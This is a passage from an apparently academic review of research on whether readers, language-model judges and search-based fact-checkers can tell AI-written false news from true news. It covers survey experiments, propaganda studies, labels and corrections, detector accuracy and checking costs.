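The largest recent experiment did include true items. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person read eight short news items about the war between Russia and Ukraine, four real and four fake. In each group, people had written two items and an AI model had written the other two. Participants rated how real each item seemed on a four-point scale and how likely they were to share it. They learned only afterwards that some items were false and that some were written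 by AI.

Participants rated 57% of the real headlines and 34% of the fake ones as mostly or completely real. Their discernment, the difference between these two rates, was 23 percentage points. On the four-point scale, the real headlines averaged 2.60 and the fake ones 2.15, a difference of 0.45.

Participants were right about 57% of the real headlines and 66% of the fake ones, or about 62% overall, which is slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They made more mistakes by doubting real news than by believing fake news. Stefkovics and Gere note that a 2025 meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay found the same imbalance across many experiments.

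That imbalance matters more outside the experiment, where most news is true. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 news items were false and people judged them as they did in the survey. They would believe 17 of the false items and doubt the other 33, but they would also doubt about 408 of the 950 true ones. More than nine in ten of the items they doubted would be true. This is only an illustration, because people may be less suspicious of ordinary news than of news about a war, but it shows why making readers more sceptical can easily do harm.

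Participants rated 47% of the AI items as mostly or completely real, compared with 44% of the human ones, a very small difference. Stefkovics and Gere also report average ratings for each kind of item, with separate figures for countries that border Russia or Ukraine and for other countries. Subtracting the average for fake items from the average for real ones gives discernment, a measure of how well participants told the two apart, which can be calculated separately for AI and human items.

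| Countries | Author | Real items | Fake items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the border | Human | 2.57 | 2.14 | 0.43 |
| Not on the border | AI | 2.64 | 2.19 | 0.45 |
| On the border | Human | 2.54 | 2.08 | 0.46 |
| On the border | AI | 2.63 | 2.13 | 0.50 |

People found the AI versions a little more believable whether or not they were true. Discernment was slightly higher for the AI items in both groups of countries. It would have been lower if AI had made the falsehoods especially deceptive.

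The way the researchers made the AI items limits what this comparison can show. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o existing headlines, some from established news outlets and some based on known false stories. For each one, the model wrote a similar title, added some text with more detail and produced a picture. In the false items, the main falsehood therefore came from the headline, not the model. The human items had photographs from the original source or a related one, so the two versions differed in their pictures as well as their wording. Local experts then translated everything from English, so participants in most countries read a translator's sentences instead of GPT-4o's.

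Willingness to share differed less between real and fake headlines than belief did. Participants were willing to share 34% of the real headlines and 26% of the fake ones, a difference of 8 points. Perhaps people care less about accuracy when they share, but the small difference could also reflect how few participants wanted to share anything about the war. People may also behave differently on social media than they say they would in a survey.

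Discernment was lower among women, younger people, those with less education and those who did worse on a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. It varied between countries, but people in nearly all of them rated real news as clearly more believable than false news.

Of the experiments with readers, this one used the material closest in form to the items by Nayab and colleagues, because participants read short pieces of news, with true ones for comparison. The falsehoods were different, however. In the survey, the fake headline was usually wrong in its central claim, which participants could compare with what they already knew about a war that had been in the news for more than three years. They would probably know far less about the date of a reprinted novel, so 23 points is probably too optimistic for many of Nayab and colleagues' items. It may be a better guide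 to swapped facts about famous people and events.

### Earlier comparisons of machine and human text

Researchers had already compared false texts by people and machines, with mixed results. In the best-known early experiment, in 2023, Spitale and colleagues showed people true and false tweets written by humans and by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. According to Stefkovics and Gere, participants rated GPT-3's false tweets as more accurate than false tweets by people.

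GPT-3 also seems to have been better at informing people, though this result is often cited as evidence that AI is better at deceiving them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that participants judged true AI tweets more accurately than true human ones and false AI tweets less accurately than false human ones. Both results would follow if people found the AI tweets more believable, perhaps because they were easier to read. Stefkovics and Gere's ratings show a weaker version of the same pattern.

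Other studies disagree about whether AI-written or human-written falsehoods mislead readers more. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (2023) reports that people found false text from models such as ChatGPT harder to detect than human-written text with the same meaning. Stefkovics and Gere cite a 2024 American experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues in which people rated AI-written fake news about COVID-19 as less accurate than human-written fake news but were equally willing to share it. The results probably depend on which human texts the researchers choose for comparison, because AI text can easily be more convincing than a clumsy human falsehood.

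This comparison is less important for a swapped fact than it seems. Nayab and colleagues' items are about as short as tweets, but the question there is whether readers can tell a model's false items from its true ones, which doesn't depend on how well people lie.

### Guessing who wrote the text

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that readers could not tell whether a person or a machine had written a piece of news. They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on short news texts by human writers and six language models. Readers used three separate sliders to rate whether a person or a machine had written each text, whether it was legitimate or fake, and how familiar they were with the topic.

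The separate sliders improve on many earlier studies, which asked only whether a text was "real" or "fake". A reader could take that as a question about who wrote the text or about whether its facts were true. A machine-written summary of a true story, for example, could be called fake because a machine wrote it, even though its facts are accurate.

The firm "no" is about whether readers can tell if a person or a machine wrote a text. Readers' average ratings for all six models fell close to the middle of the human-to-machine scale, and their ratings for human texts were almost the same. An average in the middle can mean that most readers were unsure, or that many were confident and about half of them were wrong.

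The comparison with human writing is also weak, because machines wrote about 98% of the texts. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human text. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between human and machine text would then run from about a quarter of a standard deviation in one direction to a third in the other. That would rule out a large difference but not a modest one. The researchers chose this imbalance because they mainly wanted to compare models with each other.

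Some of the published figures also conflict. Loth and colleagues say each of their 1,054 participants rated between 5 and 87 texts. That would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the total they report. Until they explain the discrepancy, their results call for some caution.

The published results don't include separate ratings for true and false texts, so nobody can calculate discernment from them. Readers found machine-written texts about as legitimate as human ones. Those who said they knew more about fake news judged legitimacy more accurately, but the correlation was 0.29, so self-reported knowledge accounted for only about 8% of the variation in accuracy between readers.

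Their most useful result for planning a test of swapped facts is that readers tire. Readers improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, then became less accurate after about 30 and increasingly answered "fake". An experiment that showed each person 60 items would find growing scepticism towards the end, which the researchers might mistake for skill at catching false items.

Loth and colleagues conclude that websites should rely less on readers' judgement and more on secure digital records of where a text came from. These records could help readers identify an article falsely attributed to a known newspaper, but they would not help readers separate Phi-4's true items from its false ones, because both would have the same recorded source.

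### A briefing on persuasion tactics

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) catalogued the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims. They sorted the tactics into 13 groups, including appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. They then tested whether learning about these tactics helped 749 American adults tell true claims from false ones.

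The researchers randomly gave participants one of four short briefings or no briefing. The full briefing described the 13 groups and which ones tend to appear together, let participants practise on three claims, and reminded them that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. The other three contained only the tactics, only the reminder, or only a prompt to think about accuracy. Participants then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o had written the 13 false claims. The seven true claims came from news outlets and official sources and covered the same events.

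Participants could tell many of the true claims from the false ones without a briefing. If one true and one false claim were picked at random, an unbriefed participant had a 76% chance of rating the true one higher. This is evidence against the idea that fluent machine-written falsehoods are generally undetectable. But the true claims did not come from GPT-4o, so some participants may have noticed a difference in style rather than factual errors.

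Discernment was 0.23 points higher on average with the full briefing than with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other measure, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one, rose from 76% to 80%, which was only just significant.

The briefing seemed to help more when people didn't know the topic. It increased discernment by 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and by 0.04 for familiar ones. Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and their test of whether familiarity mattered gave a clear result. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have changed how well they thought they knew a topic. Also, 85% of people given the longer briefings finished, compared with 92% in the other groups, and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

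Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people generally more sceptical. Any gain in discernment came from lower belief in the false claims.

### Whether the briefing would help with a plain item

Guo and colleagues suggest that such a briefing helps people who lack the facts by having them judge how a claim tries to persuade them. It may not help with Nayab and colleagues' items, because few readers know when a novel was reprinted, and a plain item with one wrong date may contain no persuasive tactics they can recognise.

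The item about the 2005 edition contains no threat, conspiracy or enemy. Someone who had just learned the 13 groups might notice that "literary enthusiasts and scholars" celebrate the reissue, which is a mild appeal to authority and popularity. But the true *House of Cards* item also mentions praise from critics. A reader who treated praise as a warning sign would doubt both items, which would lower belief without improving discernment.

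The 1898 item is a better candidate for the briefing. It mentions a lost edition and a "rare find", which appeal to scarcity, one of the tactics in the catalogue. A reader might reject the item for that reason, even though Phi-4 could have used the same language about a true fact.

A swapped fact fits one of the 13 groups, the fabrication of information. Readers cannot detect fabrication from the wording alone and would have to know the correct date or look it up.

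The catalogue has a related limitation. Guo and colleagues found that appeals to authority and to emotion each appear in about 65% of the claims that fact-checkers examined, most of which were false. This doesn't show that ordinary true news uses them less, so the reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood was a sensible addition.

Even in the experiment, few people said they relied on the tactics. Participants with the full briefing mentioned one in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% for participants with no briefing. Briefed participants may have used the tactics without mentioning them, or the briefing may have made them read more carefully. If it worked mainly by making them read more carefully, it might help a little with plain items when readers know the true fact.

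The claims in this experiment are otherwise fairly similar to swapped facts, since they were short, written by a machine, and about events that also had true claims written about them. Researchers could test the remaining difference by giving the same briefing to people who then read plain false items and the true items paired with them.

### Articles that change opinions

The persuasion experiments used longer texts and mostly left out true ones. In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed 8,221 American adults articles based on six pieces of real propaganda from Iran or Russia (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). Some participants read the original article on a topic and others read one by GPT-3. The researchers summarised each original article's main point in a sentence and asked participants how far they agreed with it.

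Only 24.4% of participants agreed with the propaganda's main point when they had read no article about it. Agreement rose to 43.5% after they read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% after they read the original propaganda. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83% of the 23-point increase from the originals. The originals were 151 to 308 words long, and GPT-3's articles were of similar length.

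Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended point. Without them, agreement after reading GPT-3's articles was 45.6%, no longer significantly different from the figure for the originals. The same problem could affect an experiment with swapped facts, because a model sometimes changes the false claim while writing it up, as Phi-4 did with the 1993 date.

An increase of 19 points from a single article is large, but it doesn't measure deception. Some of the six claims were false and others were debatable, such as the claim that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Goldstein and colleagues did not include accurate articles on equally unfamiliar topics, which might have increased agreement just as much. It is reasonable for people to change their minds when they read something new, and an article about Syrian oil may have been the only thing many participants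 had read on the subject.

After reading the original propaganda, 47.4% of respondents agreed with its main point, but only 38.7% found it trustworthy. Some people may have accepted a claim from an article they did not trust, or they may have agreed with the claim before reading.

Participants in this experiment knew little about the topics beforehand, which makes it relevant to false claims about obscure dates. Noels and colleagues describe a large experiment in which one message from a language model shifted attitudes on policy by about 6 percentage points, much less than the 19 points here. People probably have firmer opinions about policies than about drone strikes or oil fields they have never read about. Readers might be even less likely to doubt a wrong date for a reprint, although they may also forget it at once. The articles in this experiment are less similar to short news items,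 because an article has room for several paragraphs of argument for one conclusion, while a three-sentence item can include little more than the claim.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Goldstein and colleagues created their machine-written articles for an experiment, but Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) describe a real case in *Generative propaganda*. The website DC Weekly claimed to be an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It mostly copied articles from other sites until 20 September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Some articles appeared with the model's notes still in the text, which revealed its use.

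Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and tested them on 880 American adults. Reading either kind made people more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. People also found the website about equally credible in both periods.

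The clearer change was in quantity. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of subjects. AI may not explain the whole increase, because the operators may have made other changes at the same time. They also switched sources, taking many stories from Fox News and Russian state media, so the survey compares two versions of the site that differ in their source material as well as in how the articles were written.

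Most of the articles on DC Weekly seem to have provided a realistic background for a small number of invented stories, which were the operation's main falsehoods. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated one that claimed Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The people behind the site chose that story for its political effect and used AI mainly for the material around it.

This fits the earlier point that a knowledge graph is more useful for producing many unrelated errors than for planting a chosen lie. But readers of DC Weekly saw slanted articles about a war, with a clear political message, on a site designed to look like a newspaper. A wrong date in an item about a novel has no such message. The survey is good evidence that machine-written propaganda can work about as well as copied propaganda, though it gives little indication of whether people would notice or believe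 one wrong detail.

### Labels, warnings and corrections

If readers can't reliably recognise a false item, a label could warn them that a machine wrote it. Stefkovics and Gere summarise experiments by Longoni and colleagues and by Altay and Gilardi, in which people believed headlines less when a label said that AI had generated them, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. Other researchers have found that such labels do not necessarily reduce belief.

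A label that reduced belief would be a poor defence against swapped facts. The same model writes the false item and the paired true one, so both would have the same label. Readers would doubt both, and their ability to tell true from false would probably stay the same.

Spearing and colleagues tested warnings and corrections in two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. ChatGPT wrote most of a misleading article in favour of "trickle-down" economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In the second experiment, the article included invented experts and statistics. To measure the article's influence, the researchers then asked participants how much they agreed with statements about the theory. A control group read material without the misleading arguments.

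The article influenced readers about equally whether its byline named ChatGPT or an invented human author. The table shows what happened when the researchers added a warning or correction to the version attributed to ChatGPT.

| What readers saw | Significantly less influence than the article alone? | Still significantly above the control group? |
|---|---|---|
| A note after the article that ChatGPT can make mistakes | No | Yes |
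| A warning before the article about bias and invention in AI text | No | Yes |
| A correction after the article | Yes | Yes |
| Both the warning and the correction | Yes | No |

Spearing and colleagues tested the brief note only in the first experiment, the correction only in the second, and the warning in both. The warning made people trust AI-generated information less in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of the article they had just read. The researchers suggest that readers became more suspicious but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong.

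Readers of a swapped fact would face a simpler version of the same difficulty. A warning that AI invents details might make them suspicious of the item about the 2005 edition, but they still would not know which detail was wrong. They might doubt the accurate description of the novel's themes as much as the date.

The correction worked better than nothing, but the experiment did not show that it worked better than the warning. Their effects were 0.36 and 0.25 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant. The correction told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it listed common criticisms of the theory, but it did not answer each false claim.

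A correction to a swapped fact could be much more precise than the one in the experiment. It could replace the false date by saying that the season came out on 14 February 2014, which leaves nothing to dispute. Such a correction might therefore work better, particularly with readers who have no stake in the answer. Spearing and colleagues included no accurate article, so they could not test whether their warnings and corrections also made people doubt true information. An experiment with corrected and uncorrected swapped facts should include paired true items to test this.

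Someone also has to notice that the date is wrong before correcting it. Fact-checkers usually focus on claims that spread widely or could cause harm, and a wrong date for a reprinted novel would seldom do either.

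## Whether models and fact-checkers catch the false fact

Few fact-checkers would spend long checking the date of a reprinted novel, but a program could check thousands of such items, looking at how each is written or whether its facts are right.

### Why style gives little help

A swapped fact is hard to detect from style because the same model wrote the paired true item from the same instructions, with the same polish, length and confident tone. A program that recognises machine-written text would flag both. Small differences may remain, such as the lost edition that Phi-4 invented to explain an 1898 date, but a plain item with a wrong year may contain none, so a judge has to know the year or look it up.

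In 2022, Jawahar and colleagues found the same difficulty when they swapped names in articles written by people. They tested detectors on 8,000 articles, half of them altered, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. When at most one name per article had changed, a detector that used only the text was right 66% to 67% of the time. Adding facts from a knowledge graph changed its accuracy by less than two percentage points, and lowered it slightly in one of three tests.

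When a single name in an article was swapped, the detector that used the knowledge graph was right only 52% to 62% of the time, partly because the graph often had no entry for the new name. It identified fewer than one in ten of the swapped names.

Jawahar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Schuster and colleagues in which people identified manipulated text well if they could consult outside sources such as the internet.

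### The three judges in the original study

Nayab and colleagues used three language models as judges, Falcon-40B, Qwen-72B and Llama-70B, all released in 2023 or 2024. The judges had to label each item "real" or "fake" from its wording, consistency and plausibility and from what they had learned in training. They could not search the web, explain their answers or express uncertainty.

The instructions also made the task ambiguous by defining "real" as likely to be factual *or plausible*. A judge that had never heard of a 2005 edition of *The Vicar of Bullhampton* but found one plausible would be following the instructions if it answered "real". This makes the test harder for items chosen for their plausibility.

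The table shows how the judges did on Phi-4's high-plausibility false items and on the true items, which Phi-4 also wrote. The last column averages the two percentages.

| Judge | False items labelled fake | True items labelled real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 89.36 | 32.31 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-72B | 59.66 | 80.17 | 69.9 |
| Llama-70B | 59.66 | 68.03 | 63.8 |

Falcon-40B scored highest on the false items, but it also called about two-thirds of the true items fake. Averaging the scores on false and true items corrects for this. A judge that labelled everything fake would score 100% on false items and 0% on true ones, for an average of 50%, the same as expected from tossing a coin. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because 90% of the items are false, so labelling everything fake would score 90%.

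The two larger models did better than chance, although Nayab and colleagues put their accuracy on false items at around 50–60% and call it "close to random guessing". A judge guessing at random would call true and false items fake equally often. Qwen-72B called 60% of the false items fake but only 20% of the true ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. The gap was 28 points for Llama-70B and 22 for Falcon-40B. Llama-70B also caught 67% to 72% of the false items in the other three groups, well above the range Nayab and colleagues give.

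These judges do better than chance, but that is not enough to make them useful. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 news items are false and that Qwen-72B performs as it did in the test. It would flag about 30 of the false items and 188 of the true ones, so six out of seven warnings would be wrong. Falcon-40B would catch 45 of the false items but also flag 643 true ones.

The averages also don't prove that the judges knew the facts. Some may have raised their scores by noticing a dramatic opening or an unlikely story, without knowing any publication dates. Any errors in the labels would make a good judge look worse than it is.

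### Whether plausible falsehoods were harder to catch

The plausibility score was supposed to control how hard an item is to detect. Three judges and two writing models give six comparisons between high- and low-plausibility items. The table shows the percentage of false items each judge caught.

| Judge | Writing model | High plausibility | Low plausibility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | Phi-4 | 89.36 | 92.58 | 3.2 |
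| Falcon-40B | Llama-3-8B | 86.50 | 91.22 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-72B | Phi-4 | 59.66 | 57.89 | −1.8 |
| Qwen-72B | Llama-3-8B | 53.36 | 56.90 | 3.5 |
| Llama-70B | Phi-4 | 59.66 | 68.34 | 8.7 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3-8B | 67.29 | 71.81 | 4.5 |

Judges caught low-plausibility items more often in five of the six comparisons, by an average of 3.8 points across all six. Nayab and colleagues predicted this direction, but the effect is small. The choice of judge mattered far more. Tied scores may have hidden part of a real effect, and mislabelled high-plausibility items may have exaggerated it.

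In the table, Qwen-72B and Llama-70B have exactly the same score, 59.66%, on Phi-4's high-plausibility items, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The score affects both unusual comparisons, the reversed one and the one with the largest difference. The differences in the other four comparisons average 4.0 points, so the overall estimate would hardly change without the two unusual ones.

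The choice of writing model made no consistent difference. Falcon-40B and Qwen-72B did slightly worse on items written by Llama-3-8B than on those written by Phi-4, although Phi-4 is the larger model. Llama-70B did better on the Llama-3-8B items.

Nayab and colleagues also compared 25 categories of fact, and the most striking result was for travel. For items written by Llama-3-8B, both Qwen-72B and Llama-70B caught 100% of the low-plausibility falsehoods and 0% of the high-plausibility ones. But the researchers do not report how many travel items there were. If there was only one of each kind, each judge could produce this result by catching one falsehood and missing the other. A judge that normally catches 60% of falsehoods has a 40% chance of missing a single item, but only a 1% chance of missing all five in a set of five. A larger category could still produce such a result if its items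 all repeated much the same swap.

A small category could account for much of the overall difference. The researchers describe their main table's figures as averages across categories. If each of the 25 categories counted equally, a fall of 100 points in one of them would lower the average by 4 points. The overall differences for Llama-3-8B's items were 3.5 points with Qwen-72B and 4.5 with Llama-70B, so travel alone would explain nearly all of the difference for both judges. If larger categories counted for more, travel would matter less. Knowing the number of items in each category would settle this.

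The sports result is less extreme and perhaps more informative. The same two judges caught nearly all the low-plausibility falsehoods in Phi-4's sports items and about 78% of the high-plausibility ones.

### Newer models and entertainment news

The items imitate entertainment news, which some newer models tend to treat as suspect even when it is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, May 2026) tested four models on 1,421 real articles about celebrities and 379 about public affairs, all from the same collection. The models had only the text and could not search.

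GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the real entertainment articles fake, compared with 12.1% of the real public-affairs articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors with either kind of article. All of these judges except GPT-5.2 accepted a larger share of the real entertainment articles than any of the three older judges had accepted of Phi-4's true items, though the articles were different. GPT-5.2 accepted 79.1%, slightly less than Qwen-72B's 80.2%. A low rate of false alarms doesn't show that a judge can catch fakes, because a judge that called everything real would have no false alarms.

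DeepSeek-V3.2 caught only 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment articles. Averaging this with the 82.5% of real entertainment articles it accepted gives about 67%, which is within the range of the three older judges. The comparison is rough because Lai used full articles from an existing collection instead of short items with one swapped fact. Still, it suggests that a newer model does not automatically solve the problem when it has to rely on memory.

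To test whether style caused the false alarms, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the real entertainment articles to sound like public-affairs news. GPT-5.2 labeled 32% of the rewritten articles fake, up from 22% of the originals. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 10% fake both before and after the rewrite. Among 85 false alarms that Lai examined, the most common reason was that a claim about someone's private life seemed impossible to verify. Another was distrust of entertainment reporting in general.

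This matters for swapped facts because a judge biased against entertainment news might flag a false item for its topic rather than its false fact. The judge would flag the paired true item for the same reason, but in a test without true items, this bias would look like skill at detecting false facts.

Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 false alarms without significantly changing how many fakes it caught. GPT-5.2 barely improved in a smaller trial. DeepSeek-V3.2 also didn't always give the same verdict on the same article. When Lai repeated the original test on the 249 real entertainment articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 had called fake, it changed its answer on 94 of them. It had already got all of these articles wrong, so its answers would probably be more stable on a random selection.

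### Facts the judge does not know

Models are much better at rejecting false claims when they know the true fact. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested judges on false versions of well-known facts and on claims about people who do not exist. When shown the claim alone, Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 6% to 7% of the false versions of well-known facts.

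But the same judges accepted only 5% to 6% of legitimate updates to known facts. They seem to have rejected any claim that conflicted with their memory, whether it was false or newly true. Such a judge would catch a false claim about who holds an office, but would also reject a true report that someone new had taken over.

No judge could have had prior information about the invented people, and the judges rejected nearly every claim about them shown on its own. They often switched to accepting a claim when it appeared in a news report. After one report, Phi-4 accepted 21% of the false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93%. The judges accepted claims that the researchers had defined as true at nearly the same rates, so the reports made them more likely to accept a claim without helping them tell true from false.

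A model may have learned the date of a Trollope reprint from a library catalogue, but the date is probably still closer to unknowable, like the life of an invented person, than to common knowledge, like the capital of France. A swapped fact can also concern an event that happened after the judge's training ended. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of forecasting systems, found that a model judging on its own could not tell invented articles about such events from genuine news.

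An "unsure" option shows when a judge can't tell whether a claim is true. When Metales and colleagues added one, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 11% of the false claims about invented people after one report and answered "unsure" to the other 89%. Nayab and colleagues made their judges choose between "real" and "fake", so their results may mix mistaken beliefs with guesses.

### Looking the fact up

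A judge that lacks the fact can search for it. Among the newer tests, the closest to a swapped fact is in *AgentKGV* by Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), who wanted to find errors in knowledge graphs. They made false triples by replacing the true object with another that the graph uses with the same relation. They chose the object closest in meaning to the original, as measured by a language model, rather than comparing shared subjects, and excluded any replacement that matched a triple already recorded as true.

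Their system first decides whether it can judge the triple from memory. If it can't, it turns the triple into a search query, reads the top five documents and decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it rewrites the query and tries again, with a limit of eight rounds. Rewriting matters because a document may state a fact in very different words from the triple. The researchers trained the system to reach correct verdicts with few searches by rewarding right answers and applying a small penalty for every search after the first.

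The table compares this system with simpler methods that use the same small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of one score for true triples and one for false triples. Each of these combines how many of those triples a method finds with how often it is right when it gives that label.

| Method | Altered triples, rare relations | Real errors in a Korean company's graph |
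|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.656 | 0.483 |
| One search | 0.777 | 0.392 |
| Trained search system | 0.871 | 0.608 |

Searching greatly improved results on the altered triples, and the trained system needed only 1.63 searches per triple on average. The real errors were much harder to detect. A single search gave worse results than memory alone, and even the trained system scored only 0.422 on the false triples. The company's graph also differed in language, subject matter and search software, so real errors may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, a system that catches falsehoods made by a simple rule may not catch the errors that occur in practice.

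A news item is also harder to check than a triple. Heo and colleagues gave their system the exact statement to verify, but a program checking the item about the 2005 edition would first have to separate the date from the claims about Trollope's themes and the scholars' enthusiasm, and then work out which edition the item meant.

*DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, July 2026) tackles part of this problem by breaking each claim into several questions. The researchers used GPT-4 to convert the evidence supplied with three collections of claims into knowledge graphs. One language model writes the questions, a search program finds matching parts of the graph, and another language model gives the verdict. Four questions worked best, because the system missed relevant evidence with fewer and brought in repetition and irrelevant material with more.

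With Qwen2.5-7B, the system achieved an F1 score of 79.7 to 84.6 out of 100, compared with about 38 to 40 for the same model without evidence. The improvement is large partly because the model without evidence scored so low. Random guessing would score about 50 on an evenly divided set of true and false claims. The low score may be because the system also allowed the answer "not enough information".

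The graph also had an advantage because it came from evidence already collected for those claims. A checker facing a new item would have to find the evidence itself. Checking Nayab and colleagues' items against the graph they came from would be easier still, but it would prove little. The labels came from that same graph, so any program that extracted the triple correctly would match the labels, including the wrong ones.

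Nguyen and colleagues examined 200 wrong verdicts on political claims. In 48% of them, the evidence did not match the question well, and in 34% the search had missed an important aspect of the claim. Most of the failures therefore happened before the final judgement.

Systems that have good evidence do fairly well. *Verify as You Go* (2026) presents a browser extension that combines web searches with GPT-4, and reports F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.87 on two collections of political claims. Fact-checkers have already published verdicts on many such claims, so a search may find the answer directly, which would rarely happen for a reprint date. In *LiveFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 received evidence that contradicted 1,390 fake claims and labelled 83% of the claims fake. Many of its errors were refusals to give a firm verdict, which is a less serious mistake than declaring a false item true if the checker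 passes doubtful items to a person.

### When the evidence is wrong or missing

Checking a fact against sources works only if the sources are right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested models on evidence damaged in different ways. Misleading edits were among the most harmful, more so than removing passages at random. On German claims, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 70.5% with the original evidence to 30.5% after moderate editing. Swapping a fact in a source is this kind of edit, because the rest of the passage still looks relevant and correct.

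Repetition can make a model more likely to accept a false claim. Metales and colleagues showed judges three identical reports, each attributed to a different invented outlet. Phi-4's acceptance of false claims about invented people rose from 21% after one report to 90% after three. Telling the judges that the reports were all copies of one story made no significant difference to Phi-4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted none of the claims. Copying is common in ordinary news. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles, the researchers' software linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. If several websites reprinted a false item, a careless checker could mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

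For obscure facts, a checker is more likely to find no evidence either way. A search for the 2005 edition might turn up only editions from other years. The right verdict would be "not enough information", but a system that must choose between true and false has to guess.

### The cost of checking

Checking an article usually takes more work than writing it. Huang and colleagues measured both in VEX-Bench, a September 2026 test of how much work machine-written misinformation makes for fact-checkers. They gave seven models 60 topics and asked for invented articles and misleading versions of real ones. Their total of 5,880 articles includes requests that the models refused.

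Models often refused plain requests for an invented article, but refusal rates varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5 refused every such request, while GPT-5.4 refused 37% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 22%. Models that agreed did not always write falsehoods. When Huang and colleagues had another model check the articles that GPT-5.4 wrote in response to these requests, it found support for 92.5% of the claims.

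The fact-checker was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search. Its instructions were to pick out 10 to 20 separate claims from each article, search for evidence on each, read the pages it found and quote the relevant passages. It could call a claim refuted only if it found evidence against it.

In one article about the US Federal Reserve, all nine names and contact details that the checker examined were real, so checking names alone would have found no errors. Checking the claims revealed several. The article called the economist Arthur Laffer a former chairman of an advisory board on which he had been an ordinary member, an error similar to a swapped fact. It also gave the wrong figures for unemployment and new jobs, which the checker corrected from official statistics.

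An article cost on average 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. Web searches made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of checking. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost depended mostly on the price of the writing model. It was under 4 for the most expensive model and 169 for the cheapest, which wrote an article for about an eighth of a cent.

These figures are estimates and exclude human labour. Huang and colleagues assumed 2.5 cents per search and worked out the cost of the checking model from the length of its records. A three-sentence item with one important fact should be cheaper to check than a full article. At the same price per search, the 1.63 searches that Heo and colleagues' system needed would cost about 4 cents, plus the cost of running the model. But a short item is also cheaper to write, so checking could still cost several times as much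 as writing.

The true cost imbalance is larger than this ratio, because checkers have to check every article to find the false ones. If 50 of every 1,000 articles are false, as before, writing those 50 would cost about 73 cents and checking all 1,000 would cost about $179, nearly 250 times as much. However, one check can serve every reader of an article, and a stored verdict can be reused when the same claim appears elsewhere.

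Fact-checkers therefore choose what to check, and Huang and colleagues based their main score on that choice. A language model rated each article on how checkable and harmful it seemed, how authoritative its sources looked, how closely it resembled real journalism and how much work it would take to verify. The 2005 item would probably rate highly for checkability and very low for harm. These ratings describe how an article looks before anyone checks it, so they don't measure whether a checker would find the error.

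### One false detail among true ones

The checker found support for a larger share of the claims in altered articles than in invented ones. With plain requests, the shares were 52% and 40%. The gap was wider in the simple averages over all seven ways of making the request that Huang and colleagues tried, which were 63% and 26%. For the original articles, the share was about 96%.

A swapped-fact item is more like an altered article, because most of its background can be true. This is a problem for any system that scores an item by the share of claims the system can support. If an item contains five claims and only the date is wrong, it scores 80%, which is higher than the average altered article in VEX-Bench. A checker therefore has to report a verdict on each claim and treat one refuted claim as important even when the rest are correct.

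The verdicts can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues treat them as useful signals instead of established truth, because even authoritative pages contain errors and some evidence is not public. They also assume that nobody has planted false pages for the checker to find.
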